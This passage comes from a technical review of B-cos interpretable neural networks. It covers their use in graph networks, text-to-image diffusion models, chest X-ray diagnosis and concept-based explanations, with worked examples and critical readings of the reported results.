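| Conventional BERT, W(x)x | 80.8 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Converted BERT with B = 1, W(x)x | 78.1 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| Converted BERT with B = 1.5, W(x)x | 78.6 | 59.7 | 77.6 |

The conventional model's own map leaves out its biases, yet it is about as good as the best post-hoc methods. Most of the gain in comprehensiveness comes from the conversion at B = 1, which removes the biases and changes the loss but adds no alignment pressure. Raising B to 1.5 then increases comprehensiveness by 2.5 points and the pointing game score by 7.4 points. In the converted ResNet-18 without biases, raising B from 1 to 2 increased localisation by 54 points.

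The difference between an exact map and a readable one also exists for text, but it is much smaller than for images. One likely reason is that each token score sums 768 contributions, which averages out much of the noise that makes a pixel map look like static. Words, unlike pixels, are also meaningful on their own.

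## B-cos graph networks and diffusion models

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Each node has a list of features, such as the atom's element, which a graph network can use to predict whether the molecule acts against HIV. Groß, Solanki and Wolf built B-cos versions of such networks in *B-cos GNNs*.

Most graph networks work by message passing. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' lists of numbers, combines them and uses the result to update its own list. After three layers, a node has information from nodes up to three edges away. To make a prediction about the whole graph, the network combines the final lists of all nodes.

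### Adding up the neighbours

A node can have any number of neighbours, in no particular order, so a network usually combines their lists with a sum, a mean or a maximum. Groß and colleagues allow only sums. If each neighbour's list equals a matrix times the original features, then so does the sum of the lists, because it contains no other terms. They repeat this argument layer by layer to prove that the whole network has an exact linear map for each input.

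They leave other ways of combining neighbours to future work, but exactness does not require a plain sum. For a given graph, a mean is a sum divided by a fixed number, and a maximum selects entries as MaxOut does. The better reason to prefer a sum is that it preserves more information, as Xu, Hu and colleagues showed in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018). One carbon and one chlorine neighbour have the same mean as two of each, but a different sum.

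Xu and colleagues' graph isomorphism network (GIN) updates the list xᵢ of node i as follows:

new xᵢ = MLP((1 + ε) xᵢ + sum of the neighbours' lists)

The B-cos version replaces the MLP, a small stack of ordinary layers, with a stack of B-cos layers and fixes the number ε at 0. The messages are the neighbours' lists, so they need no conversion. B-cos layers also turn each node's final list into class scores, which the network adds up over all nodes.

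### A molecule with three atoms

Suppose a molecule is a chain of two carbon atoms and a chlorine atom. Each atom has two features, (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for chlorine. The network has a single B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, and the molecule's score is the sum of the unit's outputs for the three atoms.

| Atom | Features | Sum with neighbours | Cosine | Effective weights | Output |
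|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.60 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.72 |
| Carbon 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (0.54, 0.72) | 1.79 |
| Chlorine | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.99 | (0.59, 0.79) | 1.39 |

The score is about 3.9. Carbon 1 enters its own sum and carbon 2's, so it contributes 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90. Carbon 2 enters all three sums and contributes 0.36 + 0.54 + 0.59 = 1.49. The chlorine contributes 0.72 + 0.79 = 1.51. The three contributions add up to the score. Each atom here has only one non-zero feature, which gets the atom's whole contribution. If an atom had more non-zero features, the map would divide its contribution among them.

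The chlorine ranks first by contribution, which is traced back to the atoms' original features. Carbon 2 would rank first by the outputs in the last column, which also add up to the score, but each output mixes an atom with its neighbours.

The two carbons have identical features, but carbon 2 contributes more because it has more neighbours. The bonds get no contribution because they are part of W(x) rather than x, even though cutting the bond between carbon 2 and the chlorine would lower the score from 3.9 to 2.1.

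Some datasets also give features for the edges, such as whether a bond is single or double. Groß and colleagues add these to the neighbour's list before summing. They write that this preserves dynamic linearity but acknowledge that the edge features act as biases and get no contributions. As with positional embeddings in vision transformers, the contributions therefore no longer add up to the logit. This affects two of the six datasets in their experiments.

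### Accuracy on six datasets

Groß and colleagues compared B-cos networks at B = 2 with conventional GINs of the same depth and width. They also trained GSAT, a graph network that learns to ignore unimportant edges while it learns the task. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five training runs. The F1 score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

| Dataset | Task | Conventional | B-cos | GSAT |
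|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | which of two shapes a random graph contains | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | which halogens sit where on a benzene ring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MNIST-75sp | handwritten digits as graphs of image patches | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PATTERN | which nodes belong to a hidden pattern | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| NCI1 | activity against lung cancer cells | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
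| MolHIV | activity against HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The B-cos network matches the conventional one on the artificial tasks but loses 8 and 6 F1 points on the two sets of real molecules. Groß and colleagues call these losses moderate and say that GSAT trails by similar margins, but GSAT loses only 2 and 4 points. B-cos networks usually lose about one point of accuracy on ImageNet, so the loss seems larger for molecules, although F1 and accuracy are different measures.

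The gain on MNIST-75sp is uncertain because the paper gives the conventional network's score as 0.86 in one table and 0.89 to 0.90 in another. The higher score would halve the gain.

Raising B from 1 to 2 improved accuracy on real molecules, but accuracy fell slightly above B = 2. On NCI1, the F1 score on validation data rose from 0.581 at B = 1 to 0.703 at B = 2. On CIFAR-10, the same increase in B slightly reduced accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks also used MaxOut, which is non-linear even when B = 1. These graph networks have no source of non-linearity other than the B-cos layers, so at B = 1 they are linear in the node features.

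### Finding the known pattern

For three of the datasets, Groß and colleagues know which nodes determine the class. In BA-2Motif, they attach a five-node "house" or ring to a random graph. In Di-Halo-Benzene, they attach a benzene ring with two halogen atoms to a molecule from a chemical database. The class depends on which halogen is used and how far apart its two atoms are, so the relevant nodes are the ring's six carbons and the two halogen atoms. In MNIST-75sp, the relevant nodes are the patches that contain part of the digit.

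An explanation's score measures the overlap between the relevant nodes and an equal number of its top-ranked nodes. It is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If four of the top five nodes belong to a five-node house, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

Besides GSAT, the comparison includes two post-hoc methods applied to the conventional network, Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges that preserves as much information about the prediction as possible.

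| Explanation | BA-2Motif | Di-Halo-Benzene | MNIST-75sp | Milliseconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 291 to 327 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 61 to 78 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| B-cos map | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.6 to 1.2 |

The B-cos maps score highest in every comparison. They are also 60 to 100 times faster to compute than Integrated Gradients and at least 270 times faster than GNNExplainer. GSAT is slightly faster than B-cos because it needs no backward pass.

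The result on MNIST-75sp is weak evidence, since ranking the patches by brightness would give a perfect score without any network. Di-Halo-Benzene is a much better test. Its molecules average about 52 atoms, and many atoms outside the ring are also carbons, so a method has to use the molecule's structure to find the right atoms.

The comparison favours the B-cos maps in two ways. It scores nodes, while GNNExplainer and GSAT are designed to select edges. It also compares explanations of different networks, and Groß and colleagues did not run Integrated Gradients on the B-cos networks, so part of the advantage may come from the network, as it did on ImageNet.

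The scores measure whether an explanation finds the pattern a person would expect. Groß and colleagues recognise this and argue that the B-cos maps are faithful by construction because the contributions add up to the prediction. This makes the explanations complete, at least without edge features, but it doesn't show how removing the top-ranked nodes would change the prediction. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* found that an explanation can be highly faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another, so completeness cannot replace the other tests. Groß and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

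They also say that their method suits classification, where training for large outputs encourages alignment, and leave predicting quantities to future work. They could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy with their networks, so GSAT may perform better than it does in the table.

### Generating an image from a prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. At each step, a network receives the current noisy image and the user's prompt and predicts either the finished picture or the noise in the image. A fixed formula uses this prediction to compute a cleaner image, which goes back into the network. These models sometimes leave out something the user requested, and such failures are hard to detect automatically.

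A diffusion model outputs a whole image, whereas an image classifier has one output per class. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues wanted to trace the generated image back to the words of the prompt.

*DreamReader* (2026), which presents a toolkit for studying diffusion models, describes them as stacks of text encoders, denoising modules, decoders and guidance mechanisms. It notes that research often explains only one of these parts. Bernold and colleagues worked on the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. They replaced all its linear and convolutional layers with B-cos layers.

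The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention, in which each image position attends to the prompt's tokens. A B-cos layer now computes the tokens' values. This step is dynamic linear in the prompt's token embeddings, just as the attention layers in the vision transformers are dynamic linear in their inputs.

Bernold and colleagues simplified the parts around the U-Net:

- **Text encoder.** Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through CLIP's text encoder, which mixes the tokens, so the list of numbers for "hat" can also contain information about "green". They used CLIP's embeddings from before this mixing. They also masked the tokens that mark the start, end and unused positions of the prompt, so only actual words and punctuation can receive credit.
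- **Decoder.** Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. They removed this stage and generated images of only 64 × 64 pixels directly.

The noisy input and the predicted picture both have six channels per pixel (the three colours and their complements), as in the image classifiers, so the network can represent a black pixel without outputting only zeros.

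### What the reconstruction leaves out

For one run of the generator, the finished image equals W(x)x plus a remainder, where x holds the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and W(x) combines all the denoising steps. The remainder comes from the starting noise and from constants in the formula that computes each cleaner image. Bernold and colleagues used a version of that formula that adds no new noise during denoising, which keeps the remainder smaller.

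To see how much the map captures, they computed W(x)x and compared it with the picture. For a picture of a penguin with a green hat, made in four steps, the result was noticeably too dark. They then used the fact that a colour and its complement should add up to 1:

normalised red = red / (red + complement of red)

The normalised version closely matched the picture, with a mean squared error of 0.0045, or a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bernold and colleagues conclude that W(x) captures the whole diffusion process.

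That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.75 and a complement of 0.25, and the map accounts for 0.3 and 0.1 of these. The map misses 60% of the pixel's total, but the normalised red value is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which matches the original exactly. Normalising removes the darkness that showed something was missing in the raw version.

The starting noise also affects W(x), through the attention weights and the scaling factors of the B-cos layers. If a user runs the same prompt twice with different noise, x is identical but the pictures differ. The contributions divide each picture among the same words, and even if they reconstructed it perfectly, the user could not tell from them how much of its layout came from the noise.

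### One score per word

The picture has 64 × 64 × 6 = 24,576 output values, and computing every token's contribution to each of them would take a lot of computation. Bernold and colleagues instead add up each token's contributions over all pixels and channels, which takes one backward pass for the whole prompt. A token's relevance score is the absolute value of its total, divided by the sum of these absolute values over all tokens. If three tokens have totals of 60, −30 and 10, their relevance scores are 60%, 30% and 10%.

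Adding up all six channels can make the relevance score understate the effect of a word that changes the picture a great deal, because a pixel's six channels total 3 whatever the picture shows. If the word "green" adds 0.5 to a pixel's green channel and subtracts 0.5 from its complement, the pixel becomes much greener, but the two contributions cancel out in the score. Adding up only the three colour channels would prevent this particular cancellation without extra computation.

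The score also does not show which parts of the image a word affected. Bernold and colleagues list pixel-level attribution among their next steps.

### Image quality

Bernold and colleagues trained one conventional and three B-cos models on 100,000 captioned images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. They compared image quality using the FID score, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones.

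B-cos networks could produce images of similar quality to the conventional model's. Leaving out the CLIP encoder slightly improved the FID score. Quality fell when the network predicted the finished image instead of the noise, but the explanations depend on predicting the image. Noise has an average of zero, so a colour and its complement cancel instead of adding up to 1, and the reconstruction cannot be normalised.

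The B-cos model that predicted noise and kept the CLIP encoder made better pictures than the other B-cos model, but its explanations were much worse. Its reconstruction of a penguin looked like noise. After Bernold and colleagues added the starting noise back, the penguin's outline was faintly visible, but its orange beak and feet had turned bright blue. About 45% of the attribution went to the 70 padding tokens that fill the unused part of the prompt, and the end marker received more than the actual words did.

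Bernold and colleagues name the loss of image quality as the main limitation of their approach. All four models are tiny for image generators, and each trained for about three days on a single consumer graphics card. Whether the quality gap would shrink or grow in a full-sized model is unknown.

### Testing the relevance scores

Bernold and colleagues averaged the relevance of common tokens over the captions in their dataset.

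| Token | Average relevance (%) |
|---|---|
| muffins | 30.1 |
| flamingo | 27.8 |
| penguin | 17.1 |
| green | 12.4 |
| and | 6.2 |
| white | 4.9 |
| a | 3.0 |
| stock | 1.3 |

Words for visible things mostly score higher than articles and conjunctions. "Stock" scores low, which makes sense because it usually describes a photograph's licence. The scores are almost unrelated to how often a token occurs, with a correlation of −0.145. But "white" scores below "and", although a white object looks different from a black one. The averages are a plausibility check. They show that the scores match a person's expectations, but not that the scores measure each word's effect on the picture.

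A more practical use of relevance scores is to detect missing objects. When a prompt asked for a shark, which was not one of the five training subjects, the model failed to draw one, and the word's relevance was only 0.18%. Bernold and colleagues suggest generating a picture again when a score is low. One example cannot show how often this would work. A proper test would need many prompts, with people marking which objects are missing.

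A high score does not show that the model has learned a word's meaning, either. In one picture, a purple cloud appeared in a corner, and Bernold and colleagues suggest the model may associate "flamingo" with purple.

They also changed single words while keeping the starting noise the same, which tests a word's effect more directly. Replacing the highly relevant "flamingo" with "pizza" changed the picture completely, while replacing "small" with "big" changed some colours but left the structure intact. Both results fit the relevance scores, but the comparison covers only four pictures. Bernold and colleagues also caution that denoising is very unstable, which makes it hard to link a word's relevance to the change in the picture.

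## B-cos networks for chest X-rays

A radiologist who uses a model for a second opinion needs to see which part of the X-ray led to it. B-cos networks seem well suited to this because every diagnosis comes with its own contribution map. On chest X-rays, however, a regular grid ran across the maps. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) traced the grid to the way these networks shrink images, and removed it by changing that step. Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper wrote the first version in 2025. Arya, who had led the work on B-cosification, and Schiele joined them for the 2026 revision, which is the source of the figures below.

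### How shrinking an image creates a grid

An image network reduces the resolution of its signal several times between the pixels and the class scores. It usually does this with a stride of 2, which means it computes a filter's output only at every second position.

Suppose every third value in a row is bright:

1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0

Keeping every second value gives 1 0 0 1 0 0. These six values span the original twelve pixels, so the bright spots now seem to be six pixels apart instead of three. Sampling this way preserves only patterns that repeat every four pixels or more. Finer patterns turn into coarser ones that were never in the image, which is called aliasing. In a B-cos network, a false pattern in one layer changes both the dot product and the cosine in the next, so it also changes W(x) and the contribution map.

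A stride of 2 can also produce a grid more directly, even in a blank image. Suppose a filter adds three neighbouring pixels, and the network applies it at every second position. The pixel at the centre of each window lies only in that window, while the pixels next to it lie in two. If every pixel has the value 1 and every output counts equally, the contributions along the row are 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on.

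These contributions are correct, because the network uses every second pixel twice. The grid is part of the exact map, so the fault is in the network's computation. Blurring the heatmap would hide the grid, but the network would still give neighbouring pixels unequal weight. The ImageNet localisation scores would probably not have revealed the problem, because Böhle and colleagues smoothed their maps before scoring them.

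### BlurPool, FLCPooling and ASAP

The remedy is to compute the filter at every position and then shrink the result with a method that first removes fine detail. Arya and colleagues tried two such methods.

BlurPool replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood before dropping every second one. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the row above becomes 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and so on. The false pattern remains after shrinking, but the difference between its bright and dark values falls from 1 to 0.25. The blur also gives all positions the same total weight. A kept position contributes with a weight of 1/2, and a dropped one contributes with a weight of 1/4 to each of its two kept neighbours, for the same total.

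The other method uses a Fourier transform to split the signal into waves, discards those too fine for the smaller image, and transforms the rest back. In the example, this leaves 1/3 everywhere, which removes the false pattern. The original 2025 version of the study used FLCPooling, which cuts off the fine waves abruptly. This can cause ripples beside sharp edges, so the revised version uses ASAP, which gradually weakens waves as they approach the cutoff.

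Both methods are fixed linear operations, so W(x)x remains exact. They require more computation because the affected filters run at four times as many positions. In single training runs on ImageNet, they lowered the accuracy of B-cos networks by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

### Detecting pneumonia

The RSNA Pneumonia Detection dataset contains chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia, and boxes that mark the affected regions. Arya and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, converted some of them to B-cos form with B = 2 and no biases, and trained all of them on the X-rays for 30 epochs. They repeated each experiment 15 times with different random seeds and data splits.

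The table shows the averages for ResNet-50 with strong data augmentation. Recall is the share of pneumonia cases that the network detects. AUROC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy, recall and F1 scores, which imply that about 225 of every 1,000 test images show pneumonia.

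| Training | Network | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | Recall (%) | Cases found per 1,000 images | False alarms per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Conventional | 83.5 | 83.3 | 50.6 | 114 | 54 |
| Oversampling | B-cos | 80.5 | 86.7 | 74.8 | 168 | 138 |
| Oversampling | B-cos, BlurPool | 79.2 | 87.1 | 79.2 | 178 | 161 |
| Oversampling | B-cos, ASAP | 79.9 | 87.1 | 77.5 | 174 | 150 |
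| No oversampling | Conventional | 83.4 | 83.5 | 56.1 | 126 | 67 |
| No oversampling | B-cos | 84.1 | 87.7 | 55.6 | 125 | 59 |
| No oversampling | B-cos, BlurPool | 84.1 | 87.6 | 55.3 | 124 | 58 |
| No oversampling | B-cos, ASAP | 84.1 | 87.7 | 56.1 | 126 | 60 |

Oversampling shows the network pneumonia cases more often, so that both classes are equally common in training. Arya and colleagues oversample for their main results and emphasise the B-cos networks' higher recall, which is valuable when a missed case can be fatal. But compared with the conventional network, the B-cos networks add more false alarms than correctly detected cases, and without oversampling they detect no more cases than it does. A hospital could also raise the conventional network's recall by lowering the score at which it reports pneumonia.

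AUROC is a better basis for comparison because it does not depend on that cut-off. The B-cos networks lead by 3 to 4 points in both settings, so they seem to be better at telling the two groups apart. Without augmentation or oversampling, however, the standard B-cos network was level with the conventional one, and the anti-aliased versions were 2 to 3 points worse.

With ConvNeXt-base, a newer network, recall rose from 45% for the conventional version to about 80% for the B-cos versions, while accuracy fell by about 2 points. But the conventional ConvNeXt was less accurate than the much smaller ResNet-50, so its training may have gone badly.

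### Several diagnoses in one image

A patient can have several conditions at once, so a network for chest X-rays must be able to give more than one answer. B-cos networks can already do this, because they score each class separately. One X-ray can therefore produce a map for an enlarged heart and another for fluid around the lungs.

Arya and colleagues tested this on the VinBigData dataset, in which radiologists marked 14 kinds of findings. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the network ranks images with a finding above those without it, and gives more weight than AUROC to the top of the ranking.

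| Network | mAP (%) | AUROC (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 50.6 | 80.8 | 46.2 |
| B-cos | 53.5 | 91.9 | 44.5 |
| B-cos, BlurPool | 47.8 | 87.7 | 42.3 |
| B-cos, ASAP | 47.6 | 87.3 | 42.2 |

The standard B-cos network did well at predicting several diagnoses at once, but removing the grid from its maps lowered mAP by almost 6 points and AUROC by more than 4. With stronger augmentation, mAP fell by only about 2 points. On ConvNeXt-base, ASAP reduced recall from 44.8% to 31.5%. Arya and colleagues report that anti-aliasing did not make the networks significantly worse, but they say this only of the pneumonia dataset.

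The B-cos version of DenseNet-121 had a much lower F1 score than the conventional one (33.7% against 46.9%) but a much higher AUROC (92.6% against 85.0%). F1 depends on the cut-off for reporting a finding, so a better cut-off might recover part of the difference in F1, but it would not recover all of it, because mAP, which needs no cut-off, was also 3 points lower.

### Comparing the maps with the boxes

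Arya and colleagues scored the maps against the marked boxes in two ways. The first score is the share of positive contributions that fall inside the boxes. For the second, which they call mIoU, they keep only the pixels above half of the map's maximum and divide the area where these pixels overlap the boxes by the total area covered by the pixels and boxes together. The table shows both scores for ResNet-50 on the pneumonia dataset.

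| Network | Explanation | Share inside boxes (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | GradCAM | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| B-cos | GradCAM | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| B-cos | Contribution map | 24.1 | 4.7 |
| B-cos, BlurPool | GradCAM | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| B-cos, BlurPool | Contribution map | 20.1 | 10.6 |
| B-cos, ASAP | GradCAM | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| B-cos, ASAP | Contribution map | 21.1 | 9.6 |

Anti-aliasing doubles the mIoU of the contribution maps but lowers the share of contributions inside the boxes. This happens because mIoU gives low scores to maps with a few sharp peaks. If a box contains 1,000 pixels and the map has 50 pixels above half its maximum, all inside the box, the mIoU is only 5%. A coarse blob of 2,000 pixels that covers 600 pixels of the box scores 25%, although most of the blob lies outside the box.

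A grid concentrates contributions in isolated peaks, and anti-aliasing spreads them out, so mIoU would rise even if the evidence stayed in the same place. A simple control would be to blur the standard B-cos maps before scoring them. On ConvNeXt-base both scores improved, but mIoU only rose from 1.4% to about 2%. Arya and colleagues report a significant improvement in mIoU for every network and dataset, but their mIoU for ConvNeXt-tiny on VinBigData is 2.3% with both the standard network and ASAP.

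The grid clearly disappears in the example pictures, and the theory explains why. The evidence that the maps also locate disease better is much weaker.

The absolute scores are low, too. Arya and colleagues write that over 50% of "high-confidence activations" fall inside the boxes, which cover 11.65% of the image. That figure seems to refer only to the strongest contributions. For B-cos networks of either architecture, the share of all positive contributions that falls inside the boxes is 19% to 24% on the pneumonia dataset. If the boxes there cover about 12% of the image, a map spread evenly over the X-ray would score 12%. A low share doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, because the network may rely on something outside the boxes, such as the patient's position.

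The paper concludes that the contribution maps outperform GradCAM and the related method LayerCAM, but its results only partly support this. The maps have the highest share inside the boxes for ResNet-50 on pneumonia, although GradCAM has a higher mIoU on every B-cos network in the table. On VinBigData, GradCAM on a conventional ConvNeXt-tiny beats the contribution maps of all three B-cos versions on both scores.

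Arya and colleagues describe the anti-aliased maps as suitable for clinical use, but they did not ask radiologists to judge them. The boxes record only where a radiologist sees disease. Finding out whether a map helps a radiologist notice a wrong diagnosis would take a separate study in which doctors read X-rays with and without the maps.

### Skin, eyes and cells

Rio-Torto, Gonçalves and colleagues had already trained B-cos and conventional versions of DenseNet-121 to classify skin lesions, eye damage from diabetes, cervical cells and chest X-rays with up to 22 labels, in *On the Suitability of B-cos Networks for the Medical Domain*. Accuracy was 0.6 to 3.3 points lower for the B-cos versions, which the researchers call a slight drop, and F1 was 3.9 to 7.3 points lower. Training the B-cos versions took about twice as long and needed about twice as much memory.

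On skin lesions, starting from weights that were already aligned helped more than starting from weights already trained for the task. A B-cos network that began from a B-cos network trained on ImageNet reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for one that began from a conventional network trained on skin lesions.

Rio-Torto and colleagues also tested the explanations more broadly than most B-cos studies. On chest X-rays, 28.7% of the B-cos map's positive contributions fell inside the marked regions, compared with 23.7% for GradCAM on the same network and 13.7% for GradCAM on the conventional one. But when they removed the most important parts of the image step by step, GradCAM did slightly better than the map. When they altered the X-ray slightly, the map changed far more than the post-hoc explanations did. They concluded that B-cos maps are more localised, but not clearly better overall.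 Each test used at most 100 images, all of which every network had classified correctly.

The best evidence from medical experts is still the blinded ranking in Tran and colleagues' study, which favoured B-cos vision transformers. The ranking covered 88 images, 32 of colorectal tissue and 56 of white blood cells. The B-cos transformer highlighted nuclei and other structures that matter for diagnosis, while the conventional one often highlighted cell edges.

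Tran and colleagues also converted a Swin transformer, which restricts attention to small windows of the image. Here the B-cos version scored higher on F1, with 91.5% against 89.1% on colorectal tissue and 53.0% against 48.2% on blood cells, and pathologists again found its heatmaps more plausible. But none of the three medical studies asked doctors to judge the contribution maps.

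## Tracing predictions through concepts

A contribution map shows where the evidence for a class lies in an image, but often not what the evidence is. *CRAFT*, a paper on extracting concepts from trained networks, gives the example of an ordinary ResNet that mistakenly detects a shovel in a photograph. The heatmap marks the important pixels but does not explain the mistake. B-cos maps have the same limitation. If the map for "school bus" highlights the side of a bus, the network may be responding to the yellow paint, the row of windows or the overall shape.

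Maps of single neurons can help, but one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits a layer's activations into concepts. It can compute exactly how much each concept adds to a logit and which pixels activated that concept.

### Rewriting a layer as concepts

FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a B-cos network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input using only a few active concepts at a time. Its encoder computes a strength for each of thousands of concepts and sets all but the few largest to zero. Its decoder stores one vector per concept, multiplies each vector by the concept's strength and adds up the results. The autoencoder learns the concepts during training, and a person can name one afterwards by looking at the images that activate it most.

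Let a be the layer's activation, E the encoder matrix and D the decoder matrix. An ordinary encoder computes ReLU(Ea + b), where b is a bias. FaCT has no biases in the encoder or the decoder. Setting a concept to zero is the same as setting its row of E to zero, so the concept strengths u are linear for a given input:

u = E(a) a = E(a) W_front(x) x

logit = W_back(Du) Du

W_front is the map of the layers before the autoencoder, and W_back is the row for one class in the map of the layers after it. The first line divides each concept's strength among the pixels, and the second divides the logit among the concepts. Biases in the autoencoder would make both divisions incomplete.

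### An example with two concepts

Suppose a layer's activation for a photograph of a school bus is (4, 3, 1). The autoencoder has a "wheel" concept with the vector (1, 0, 0) and a "yellow" concept with the vector (0, 1, 0). It finds strengths of 4 and 3, so its reconstruction is (4, 3, 0). A B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and B = 2 then scores the class "school bus":

linear output = 0.6 × 4 + 0.64 × 3 = 4.32

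cosine = 4.32 / 5 = 0.864

logit = 0.864 × 4.32 = 3.73

"Wheel" contributes 0.864 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.07 and "yellow" contributes 0.864 × 0.64 × 3 = 1.66. The layers before the autoencoder divide the two strengths among the regions of the photograph. Multiplying each region's portion by the same factors gives its share of the logit.

| Region | Strength of "wheel" | Strength of "yellow" | Contribution to the logit |
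|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3.5 | 0 | 1.81 |
| Side of the bus | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.65 |
| Road | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3.73 |

An ordinary contribution map would show only the last column. The middle columns also show that the side of the bus contributes to the prediction because it is yellow.

The autoencoder failed to reconstruct the 1 at the end of the activation. The original B-cos network would have used it and computed a logit of 4.52. FaCT passes only the reconstruction to the next layer, so the missing part has no influence on its prediction. The concept contributions are therefore exact for FaCT but not for the network it was built from, and FaCT loses accuracy if the missing part contained useful information. Methods like CRAFT leave the original network unchanged, so they have to estimate each concept's importance to a computation that does not use the concepts.

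In a real network, the autoencoder processes each position in the layer separately, and a concept's strength is the sum of its activations over all positions. A logit may weight these positions unequally, so the pixels that activate a concept can differ from the pixels through which it affects the logit. Maps of both can be computed exactly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two maps and show the one for concept strength throughout.

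With autoencoders at two layers, the same method can trace a late concept back to earlier ones. In a picture of a school bus, an early concept for curves supplied 2.9% of the strength of a late wheel concept. An early concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" logit, so most of the logit came from other concepts.

### Accuracy and the number of concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added autoencoders with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts to frozen, pretrained B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3 points at every layer in their main comparison. This drop is in addition to the accuracy that B-cos networks usually lose relative to conventional ones. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, a ResNet-34 lost less than 1 point. The autoencoder adds under 0.2 milliseconds per image.

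The selected versions allow 16 to 64 active concepts at each position. The last block of a ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions, so even 16 concepts at each could add up to 784 different concepts for one photograph. Far fewer are enough to cover 80% of the positive contributions to a single logit. Allowing more active concepts improves accuracy, and early layers need more of them than late layers to reach the same accuracy.

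A few early-layer concepts are active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts store average features, which the autoencoder needs because it has no biases. If so, they work much like a bias term, as the edges of photographs and the markers around texts did in other B-cos networks. They appear in the explanation, but readers learn little about a particular image from a concept that is present in every image.

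### Deleting concepts

To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order from most to least important and measured how quickly the logit and the accuracy fell. They used eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Ranking the concepts by exact contributions made both fall faster than ranking them by gradients or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance by switching off random sets of concepts.

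This test is fairer than most of the localisation comparisons because all the rankings apply to the same concepts in the same network. However, Sobol indices were at a disadvantage. There were so many concepts that the researchers could practically run only 4 sampling rounds, compared with the 32 used in CRAFT, and even those took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

Deleting just a few early-layer concepts caused accuracy to collapse because they included the always-active ones. When the researchers protected these from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, but the exact contributions still gave the best ranking.

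### Measuring consistency

A concept is useful to a reader only if it responds to the same kind of thing in different images. Researchers have usually checked this against hand-drawn outlines of object parts, but nobody had outlined many of the concepts that FaCT finds, such as a ship's mast or the white stripe on a dog's face. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead compare images using DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Their C²-score works as follows:

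1. For each image that strongly activates a concept, average the DINOv2 features over all pixels, weighted by the concept's pixel map.
2. Compute the cosine between these averages for every pair of images, giving more weight to images that activate the concept strongly.
3. Average over all concepts and subtract the result for random maps.

Subtracting the random result matters when comparing methods. Random maps score 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class, because photographs of the same kind of object are already alike. Without the correction, a method that finds separate concepts for each class would look better than it is.

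In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 for consistency and the B-cos network's own channels scored 0.09. In the third block of DenseNet-121, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11. FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than those of CRAFT and another post-hoc method, but that comparison is harder to interpret because CRAFT's concepts came from a conventional network and had coarse, enlarged heatmaps. Such heatmaps mix in features from neighbouring regions, which could lower the score by itself.

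The concepts also depend partly on how the autoencoder is trained. Autoencoders trained on the same layer with different numbers of active concepts had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. Each one still exactly explains its own version of the model.

### What 38 people could recognise

The researchers also asked 38 volunteers whether the concepts of a DenseNet-121 made sense. They randomly selected 100 early and 100 late FaCT concepts, plus 30 early and 30 late B-cos channels. For each, they showed the ten images that activated it most strongly, together with the pixel maps. They also showed every FaCT concept without the maps, for a total of 460 questions. Each participant answered 46 of them on a scale from 1 to 5, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept.

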